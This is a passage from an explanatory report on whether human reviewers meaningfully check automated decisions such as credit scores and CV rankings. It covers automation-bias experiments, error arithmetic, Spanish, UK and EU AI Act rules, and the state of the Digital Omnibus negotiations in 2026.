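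These results do not refute the older research. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes flight experiments from 1999 in which people with an automated aid cross-checked less and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. It also describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but that its size and duration seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A reviewer who has little time and whose manager dislikes exceptions may follow a score they would have ignored in an experiment.

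### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a system makes 2,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 40% of the errors and mistakenly overturns 5% of the correct decisions. She fixes 40 decisions but makes 95 others wrong (5% of 1,900), raising the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 155. Fewer than a third of her 135 changes are improvements.

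The correct decisions outnumber the wrong ones by 19 to one, so the review helps only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. If she catches 40% of the errors, she must overturn no more than about 2% of the correct decisions.

| What changes | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 95 | 155 |
| She catches 80% of the errors | 80 | 95 | 115 |
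| She overturns only 1% of the correct decisions | 40 | 19 | 79 |
| Two independent reviewers must agree before overturning | 16 | 5 | 89 |
| She reviews only 200 contested decisions, 60 of them wrong | 24 | 7 | 83 |

Doubling the share of errors the reviewer catches isn't enough. Even if she caught all 100, she would still turn 95 correct decisions into wrong ones. It helps much more if she leaves correct decisions alone, for instance under a rule that she must find a specific fault before changing a decision.

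The last row is the most relevant to Article 22(3). The reviewer is no better than before, but 30% of the decisions she sees are wrong instead of 5%, because people with good reasons are more likely to complain. This makes human intervention on request look more promising than human involvement in every case, although intervention on request also leaves 40 errors that nobody contested.

Review also helps more when the system is worse. If the system got 400 of the 2,000 decisions wrong, the original reviewer would correct 160 errors and introduce only 80. That would still leave 320 wrong decisions, so the controller would do better to fix the system.

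All these figures give every mistake the same weight. If the 2,000 decisions are refused loans, the 40 repairs give loans to people who should have had them, while the other 95 changes give loans to people who will probably not repay. Someone who considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as an unwise loan would approve of the review, since 3 times 40 is more than 95. A bank would probably weigh the two mistakes differently, and so might a borrower left with a debt she can't repay.

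### If the system is better than the reviewer

Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018), in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, read the regulators' guidance as implying that a system must always count as solely automated if its controller expects it to decide better than people do, even if a person signs the decisions. They reasoned that if reviewers routinely disagree with such a system, their disagreement is arbitrary at best and harmful at worst, and if they never disagree, they have no influence on the result.

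On this view, a bank can't advertise its model as more accurate than its staff and also claim that the staff's involvement takes its decisions outside Article 22. It must rely on one of the exceptions and offer a review on request. Veale and colleagues add that this review must also have meaningful human input, because otherwise people could contest the reviewed decision for the same reason as the original. The argument therefore applies to the review as well, since the same staff have to check the same superior model.

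The argument is convincing if "better" means better in every kind of case. Usually it means better on average, and a less accurate reviewer can still improve on a system if she knows where it fails. Suppose that 60 of the 100 errors come from 100 files in which the credit agency has confused two people, and the other 40 are scattered among the remaining 1,900 files. The reviewer decides only those 100 files afresh and gets 10 of them wrong. This leaves 50 wrong decisions instead of 100, although her error rate of 10% is twice the system's. Veale and colleagues themselves recommend building systems in which people can add to the machine's results.

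She can do this only if she has evidence of which files are mixed up, such as a second date of birth or a complaint from the applicant. Reviewers who check airline matches get such evidence by comparing passports. In a case study of lending, HIIG also calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases, but it did not measure how often loan officers were right. Better evidence comes from a series of experiments about flats in New York.

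### The flat with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with the help of a model. Everyone could see eight facts about each flat, including its size and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some participants had a model that used all eight, while others had one that used only size and bathrooms. Half the participants also saw how the model worked, including the amount it added for each bathroom and square foot, while the other half saw only its prediction. The models made the same predictions for nearly all the flats, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from the presentation.

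For ordinary flats, people who had a model's prediction made more accurate estimates than people without one, but the model alone was more accurate still. Many participants made their estimates worse by adjusting the model's prediction. Participants followed a two-variable model whose workings they could see no more closely than an eight-variable model whose workings were hidden, although they were better at predicting the two-variable model's output.

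The researchers then included a flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Both models added 350,000 dollars per bathroom regardless of how many bedrooms the flat had, so their predictions were much too high. This time the order reversed, and people with a model corrected some of its error and came closer to the true price than it did. Those with the two-variable model did so partly because they knew the number of bedrooms, which their model did not use. But people who had never seen a model came closer still, probably because they had no inflated number to start from.

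People can correct a model when they notice something it has ignored, even without special training. But seeing the model's answer also makes them more likely to repeat its mistakes, so a reviewer who looks at the score first may do worse than one who looks at the evidence first.

In the first two experiments, participants also estimated the price of an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Those who could see how the model worked corrected its price estimate less than those who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat. In a further experiment with 800 people, half saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and among those who received it, seeing the model's workings no longer made estimates significantly worse.

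The result qualifies the case for readable scorecards. A reviewer who can follow every step of a calculation may concentrate on it and overlook an unusual fact about the case. However, the researchers could design flats that their models would get wrong only because they could read the models. Readable models may therefore help someone testing a system in advance more than someone reviewing a single case.

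*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If the explanation is "rejected because of a debt of 4,000 euros from March", the reviewer can check it in minutes. If it is that the applicant's shopping pattern contributed 3 percentage points, checking it is not much easier for her than predicting a default herself. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the professionals who had a model saw a grade for each characteristic it used, but these grades did not help them choose better applicants.

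### Ways to improve the review

A controller could hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has written down her own. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. In one of the experiments with flats, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned anything about a model. Those who then saw how the model worked were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the test of the warning, because the researchers did not randomly assign people in the same experiment to judge before or after seeing the model.

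Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the algorithm's advice may still reject correct advice. The participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* also decided first, and they discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The method therefore suits an office whose staff almost never depart from the advice, but it would probably not have helped the professionals who already ignored nearly half of the strongest recommendations.

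At the invented bank, the reviewer could decide afresh from payslips and a conversation before looking at the score. If her decision and the score disagree, she knows she has to find out why.

Warnings about unusual cases have the best experimental support here, but they are harder to write for a large model. Three bathrooms are obviously too many for one bedroom, but with 400 variables, almost every applicant has some rare combination, and a reviewer who gets a warning about every file will soon stop reading them. The bank would need to find out which combinations tend to cause errors in its model.

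*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers with cases that are known to be wrong. A controller could also mix such cases into reviewers' daily work to measure how many they catch. If a reviewer finds 20 of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between about 26% and 54%. With only ten planted errors, the range would be so wide that the controller would learn little. The controller must also include cases known to be correct, since otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by overturning everything.

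The kind of errors the office plants matters as much as the number. If it plants only mistyped figures, it may find that its reviewers catch 82% of them but not learn that they catch 31% of the errors that require knowledge of the rules. The office must also use invented people in these cases or remove the cases before it sends any letters.

None of these experiments tested whether planted errors make reviewers more alert. Beck and colleagues came closest. The AI's first three answers were all wrong for half of their participants and all correct for the other half, but this made no clear difference to how well people checked the next seven. The researchers describe no feedback on the first three answers, so participants who missed the errors would not have learned from them. Reviewers who are told soon afterwards that they approved an obvious mistake might react differently.

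Reviewers are often required to give written reasons, and the effect depends on whether they must do so only when rejecting a decision or also when upholding one. Half of Beck and colleagues' participants had to enter the right number whenever they rejected the AI's answer. They rejected fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones, so their accuracy hardly changed. In an office where nearly all decisions are correct, rejecting fewer of them could be useful. Where reviewers already accept almost everything, it would be better to require reasons for upholding a decision as well, so that agreeing is not always less work. Entering a number is much simpler than explaining a decision, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about written reasons.

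The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's study, recommends giving reviewers guidelines on when to override a recommendation and data on their own performance and possible biases. The proposals respond to participants' requests, but the study did not test them. Performance data might gradually make a loan reviewer stricter, because the bank can tell her which of her approvals ended in default but not which of her refusals were mistakes.

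### Who should prove that review works

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that governments have relied on human oversight without checking whether it works. His 2022 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts from around the world, including the GDPR. These texts rarely cited evidence that oversight protects people. Green read the vast majority of research as suggesting that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them.

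He thinks a rule that permits an algorithm as long as a human checks it is worse than ineffective. It can make a bad algorithm acceptable, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official who approved the result. In the worked example, that official would be responsible for 155 wrong decisions, although she had no say in which system was used or how much time she got for each file.

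Green would still allow agencies to use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. It would also have to provide evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had been able to examine this justification and a democratic process had approved it.

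The proposal puts the burden of proof on the right party, because an employment office can measure how its staff decide with and without a profile, and a jobseeker can't. But the evidence may be expensive or slow to collect, and a small town might give up a harmless program because it couldn't afford a study. A decision that can take away someone's income could reasonably require more evidence than one about a parking permit. Green also wrote about governments, and a bank has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval.

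Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, argue from the GDPR's existing rules that Article 22 works poorly if it is treated only as a right that individuals exercise. A person usually can't find out what a human reviewer did, and if the reviewer's involvement takes the decision outside Article 22, no separate right gives the person access to that reviewer. Lazcoz and de Hert therefore treat human intervention as part of the controller's accountability, so the controller must be able to show that the reviewer actually helps it comply with the law.

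They would use the data protection impact assessment for this purpose, before the system starts and for as long as it runs. The bank could record how many planted errors its reviewers catch, how many correct decisions they overturn and how long they spend on a file. If the numbers resemble the worked example, the bank would have to change the review or the system. This approach also covers private companies and needs no new law.

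Its weakness is that the controller writes the assessment and generally doesn't have to publish it. A bank that wants a favourable result can plant errors that are easy to catch. Green's public examination would make this harder, so the two proposals complement each other. Both are arguments about how to organise oversight, and neither work reports a trial. Lazcoz and de Hert also warn that human intervention is "not a panacea" and will not work without proper governance.

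### From twelve choices to a real complaint

Most of these experiments were much simpler than the review of a Big Data decision. The professionals saw six characteristics of each applicant, the people who priced flats saw eight facts, and those who checked emissions had a single table. None of them had to review 400 variables from 12 sources. They probably wouldn't have done better with more data, but the experiments can't show how much worse they would have done, or whether good software would have made up for it.

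The tasks were also short. Over time, reviewers in an office may become bored, learn which mistakes the system tends to make, or forget how to decide without it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits. A test that ended after 12 cases would have missed that return. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a machine gradually erodes the skills this requires, especially for rare and difficult cases. A loan officer who has spent five years only checking scores may no longer be able to judge an application from payslips. Her employer could counter this by having her decide some applications each week without a score.

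The experiments mostly resemble human involvement before a decision. The largest difference is that a request under Article 22(3) comes from the person affected, who believes the decision is wrong and may be able to explain why. This gives the reviewer a reason to look closely and someone to question. But the reviewer's employer has already made the decision, and changing it means admitting a mistake.

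Applicants in the Joint Research Centre's study could not tell the professionals that their recorded income was out of date or that they had interviewed badly because they were ill. Researchers could add such statements, some true and some invented, to half of the files and let the professionals ask for documents. This would test whether the professionals can use applicants' statements to find the algorithm's mistakes, and how often they believe false statements.

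## Newer rules on what counts as human review

Since the Article 29 Working Party revised its guidelines in 2018, regulators and legislators have described the human reviewer in more detail. Most of these descriptions deal much more with her powers, training and standing in the organisation than with the data she reviews. The main exception is *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a set of criteria published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD).

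| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the reviewer needs | Data behind the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEPD criteria | Recommendation | Power, training, independence, information, tools and time | She should know how the controller collected the inputs and what data the model contains |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force | "Meaningful" involvement | The extent of profiling matters |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not yet applicable | Competence, training, authority and support | She must understand the output but need not trace one person's data |
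| Digital Omnibus, Commission proposal | Under negotiation | Nothing new | Nothing new |

### Spain: information and time

The AEPD recommends judging a person's role in a decision under four headings, beginning with the power to change the outcome. In its example, an inmate applies for parole, an algorithm predicts the risk that he will reoffend, a judge decides, and a prison officer carries out the decision. The officer can't change the prediction or the decision, so this isn't the kind of human role that counts. The AEPD calls the power to change a decision "competence", which is confusing because the working party used that word for the ability to judge one. The AEPD puts that ability under a separate heading, preparation and training. For example, a health professional who checks an automated diagnosis should specialise in the relevant field.

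The third heading is independence and diligence. An organisation that has invested in a system may discourage its staff from questioning it, limit how many decisions they can dispute, or put them at a disadvantage for disputing any. The Polish case workers could overrule the computer, but if they did fear having to justify each change, the AEPD would have reason to doubt their independence. Reviewers may also defer to the machine without pressure from management. The AEPD therefore wants continuous checks on how they work and, in some cases, a second person.

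Finally, reviewers must be able to step in before the decision takes effect, which may be impossible if a system turns someone away shortly before a flight. They also need software that displays the data in a form they can analyse, and enough time for each decision. The AEPD gives the example of an employee who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages every day. She would have to read 21 pages a minute, so she could not supervise the decisions in practice.

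For a Big Data decision, the most demanding requirement is the AEPD's view that the reviewer must be able to know everything that influences the automated decision. Besides the person's own data, this could include how the controller collected the inputs, the data implicit in the model, the context the system ignored and the system's limits. At the invented bank, the reviewer would see the entry "usually home after 11 p.m." in the file. She would also need to know that the entry comes from an app's location records, how the supplier matched those records to the applicant, and that the model does not account for night work.

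A bank that took these criteria seriously would need about 17 full-time reviewers to handle ten requests a day, at 800 minutes per file. If it only had to confirm the applicant's identity with each of the 12 sources, at ten minutes per source, it would need two or three. The criteria therefore give the bank a good reason to find out where its errors come from, or to buy data from fewer suppliers.

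The criteria from the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, don't fully solve the problem of missing information, because a data broker may refuse to explain how it produced a label. The AEPD doesn't specify how much missing information is too much, and courts don't have to follow its recommendations. But the criteria make it possible to find a reviewer inadequate for not knowing where the data came from, even if the reviewer has a law degree and is free to decide either way.

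### Job applicants whom nobody reads about

The AEPD has applied similar reasoning to a company that planned to use an AI tool to analyse CVs, score applications and rank them. As Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* recounts, the company described it as a support tool and said that a human would always make the final recruitment or promotion decision, that the tool didn't analyse sensitive characteristics, and that it was audited periodically. The AEPD still issued a formal warning, which is a preventive measure, not a sanction, and doesn't require certainty that a breach would occur. It said the decision-maker must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion that the tool has not predetermined.

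The company's assurance is weaker than it looks, because a ranking affects the people at the bottom before anyone makes a final decision. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads the 25 applications that the tool ranks highest. She may be genuinely involved in deciding on those 25, studying them carefully, rejecting the first and hiring the nineteenth, but the other 475 applicants lost their chance because of the ranking alone. The SCHUFA judgment suggests treating the ranking as the decision if the recruiter never looks further down.

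She could read 25 of the remaining applications at random. If five of them deserved an interview, the tool probably missed between 40 and 185 good applicants among the 475. That is a strong reason to change the tool, but it doesn't help the applicants whose applications she didn't read. For them, the company needs an exception under Article 22 and must offer a review on request.

On 11 November 2026 the EDPB announced that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027, the sixth of its kind, will concern automated decision-making in recruitment. The authorities will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the related right of access, where employers use automated tools to screen candidates. National authorities will decide in the coming weeks whether to join, and the action will start during 2027.

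Combining the two rights makes sense because an access request is one of the few ways for a rejected applicant to find out whether a person opened her file. The authorities can also ask employers for records of how far down the list recruiters read, how long they spent on each application and how often they departed from the ranking. Recruitment is a relatively easy place to start, since a CV is short and a recruiter can judge it without the score. The findings may be less useful for credit or fraud models unless the authorities also look at recruitment tools that add test results, video interviews or data from other companies.

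### The United Kingdom: automation allowed, with safeguards

British law used to have the same prohibition as the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) explains that controllers may now generally take significant decisions by machine, except where they process special category data such as health records. Controllers must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

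The new British text defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which moves the working party's idea from guidance into law. Article 22A also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision is reached by profiling. This is the closest the text comes to the problem of Big Data. A reviewer should presumably have to do more to make her involvement meaningful if the decision rests on a 400-variable profile than if it rests on a payslip. But the article doesn't distinguish between profiles drawn from one source and those drawn from twelve, and it doesn't require her to examine any particular data.

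Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, a government minister, make regulations specifying cases in which human involvement is or is not meaningful. The minister could rule out approval by an employee who never opened the file, or accept a brief look at a score as enough. Either rule would give companies more certainty, but a regulation written in advance can describe only the procedure. It cannot settle whether the reviewer understood the score in a particular case, which is a question of fact.

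The reform also reduces what a company gains from using a token reviewer. In the EU, a controller that persuades a court that its employee was really involved in a decision escapes a prohibition, whereas in Britain it usually escapes only the duty to provide safeguards. A British lender can therefore admit that a machine decides and offer a review afterwards. But if an employee genuinely considered an application before it was refused, the applicant still has no right to a second review under these articles, even if the employee considered it badly.

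The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. It had asked some employers about automated recruitment and concluded that they needed more consistent human involvement, more transparency and better monitoring for bias. In the draft, the ICO expects businesses to assess the level of human involvement thoroughly and to be cautious about letting a tool make final decisions rather than just analyse candidates' data. Dechert adds that the ICO expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews.

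A reviewer can't learn from testing which files deserve the closest look. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways to direct her attention to cases where the model's prediction is uncertain. With selective abstention, the software hides uncertain predictions, so she decides those cases without them. With selective friction, she sees every prediction, but the uncertain ones have a yellow flag.

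Uncertainty is measured by entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it gives both outcomes equal probability. Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstention, which sends uncertain cases to a manual process, is legally riskier than friction under British equality law. People from groups that are poorly represented in the data tend to receive more uncertain predictions, so a lender using abstention would send them more often to the manual process, which is slower and less consistent. Friction avoids some of this because the reviewer sees the prediction in every case, but it remains unclear whether friction improves decisions in practice.

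The idea needs adjusting for a lender like the invented bank. If the bank flagged every score with an entropy of at least 0.9, it would flag applicants whose risk of default is between about 32% and 68%. It refuses everyone above 12%, so these applicants are far above the limit. The applicant with a score of 18% has an entropy of 0.68 and would not be flagged. Neither would someone at 12.5%, for whom one corrected entry could change the decision. Flagging scores near 12% would be more useful. Neither kind of flag would reveal that half of the entries belong to a namesake, because a model can produce a confident score from the wrong person's data.

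### The AI Act: a well-equipped overseer

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Unlike Article 22, it doesn't cover simple programs. Jackson Lewis' *Five Steps For Amended EU AI Act Compliance (Podcast)* (2026) explains that the key criterion is inference. A tool that learns from past hiring decisions to rank candidates is AI, but a spreadsheet that filters them by years of experience isn't. The act would therefore not require human oversight of the invented benefits formula, even though Article 22 probably applies to it.

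The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, this means the person overseeing a system must be able to understand and critically assess an output and, where appropriate, disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires deployers, such as the bank or employer that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority", and to support them.

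Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will treat a warning in the manual as enough, and argue that the act requires measures that reduce the bias. They also point out that providers control the interface and the instructions, while deployers largely control workload, training and working conditions. A provider could design an excellent interface for a bank that then gives its staff three minutes per file. The act doesn't mention the opposite tendency, to reject good advice, which was the bigger problem in the experiment with professionals in Italy and Germany.

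Data from several sources create a similar division between the provider and the bank. The provider can make the software display which entries raised a score, but may not know that the bank's phone data mix up customers with the same name. The bank can discover this, but may not know how it affects the model's output. The reviewer needs to know both, but Articles 14 and 26 don't require her to trace an applicant's data back to 12 suppliers or set out how to do so. They mainly concern whether she can interpret and overrule the system's output.

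Under the act, overseers should look beyond accuracy and protect fundamental rights, which can be hard to do from individual cases. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get an interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, and the system fails the provider's test. But one more interview for a woman would make the rates equal, so the overseer may reasonably think the selection was fair. She also can't rely on the provider's threshold alone, because EU discrimination law sets its own requirements.

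Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a company's decisions can still fall under Article 22 even if it meets all these duties in Articles 14 and 26. A 2021 opinion by the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, gives some support to the view that meeting the duties means decisions are no longer solely automated. It stated that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right in Article 22, but "could" leaves open the possibility that oversight fails to do so.

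One argument starts from the SCHUFA judgment, which depended on the score's influence rather than the bank employee's formal power. The AI Act instead sets requirements for how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises its oversight. A trained employee who knows about automation bias and can override the score may still follow it in almost every case. The bank would then have complied with the AI Act but still need an exception under Article 22.

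This argument is convincing, but the two laws may converge more in practice. The Austrian court that approved the jobseeker profiles relied on training, explanations and monitoring as evidence that advisers would not simply follow the estimate. A bank could use its AI Act paperwork as the same kind of evidence. A bank that had not trained its reviewers would struggle to convince a court that their involvement was real.

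Laux and Ruschemeier identify another gap in the AI Act. A provider can assess its own system as not high-risk if, for example, the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias makes such review hard to guarantee. The gap is smaller for the decisions discussed here, because the act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

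### The Digital Omnibus: does a human alternative matter?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 itself as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The AI Act amendment from the same package is already law, but the GDPR part is not.

The Commission's version would replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a rule on when such decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, describes this as a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions. Logically, both wordings forbid solely automated decisions unless a law, a contract or consent allows them. But courts also interpret words by their purpose. The CJEU read "decision" broadly to prevent gaps in people's protection, and it might have less reason to do so if the article began by describing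 what controllers may do.

The second change, which would matter more, would let a controller consider automation necessary for a contract even if a person could take the same decision. Regulators currently look for effective and less intrusive methods, so a lender that handles 20 applications a day will find it hard to show that it needs a machine. Under the proposal, having an employee with time to read the applications would no longer count against the lender. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

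Business supporters regard the change as a clarification. They see no reason to prohibit automation merely because a human could have decided, as long as the company offers a review and meets the other conditions. Critics tend to overlook that a company that no longer had to claim human decisions were impractical could automate the very decisions a person can easily review, such as a loan based on a payslip and a list of debts.

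However, the Commission's wording doesn't limit the exception to such cases. A lender could also rely on it for the 400-variable model, and a human would then review the applicant's case only after a complaint. The proposal doesn't give that reviewer more time, more information or a simpler model. A better compromise would allow the exception only where the review works, for example by requiring the lender to show that its reviewers find a reasonable share of planted errors.

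People may also find it harder to collect the evidence they need for a review. Because the Commission had not carried out an impact assessment, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested the amendments on four past workplace cases for the European Trade Union Institute, including those of Uber and Ola. They concluded that employers would have broader grounds to refuse access requests, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* on the news site netzpolitik.org. An employer could argue that a worker wanted the data for an employment dispute rather than for data protection. A driver who can't find out which trip led to his deactivation has little evidence to give even a conscientious reviewer.

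The Commission says the package will save businesses up to 5 billion euros by 2029. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission also maintains that the proposal is not intended to weaken protections. More than 100 civil society organisations see the proposal as a covert attempt to dismantle those protections. The EDPB and the EDPS adopted a joint opinion on the proposal on 11 February 2026.

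Member state governments in the Council have been more cautious than the Commission. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a later version added a statement to recital 38 that individuals have the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to automated processing of their data. The June 2026 draft would let a controller treat an access request as excessive if the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention. This is safer for workers than a rule against using the data for other purposes, but much depends on what courts consider abusive.

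Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that the Council is weakening the reform by shortening the articles, lengthening the recitals and leaving more interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. For Article 22, this would preserve the present test of necessity, because that test comes mainly from the regulators' guidelines. Companies would also remain unsure how much human review is enough.

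The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Automated decisions are not among the main changes listed in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* or Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Governments may therefore no longer support the Commission's necessity test, but the European Parliament could still revive it.

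Parliament had not adopted a position by late November. noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 of the amendments its members have tabled on the GDPR and the rules for cookies and online privacy. Most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members have defended the existing ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals, according to noyb's account in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. In March the heads of government asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, but that now looks out of reach because the institutions can begin negotiating only after Parliament has voted. Until an agreement takes effect, controllers in the EU have to follow Article 22 as it stands.
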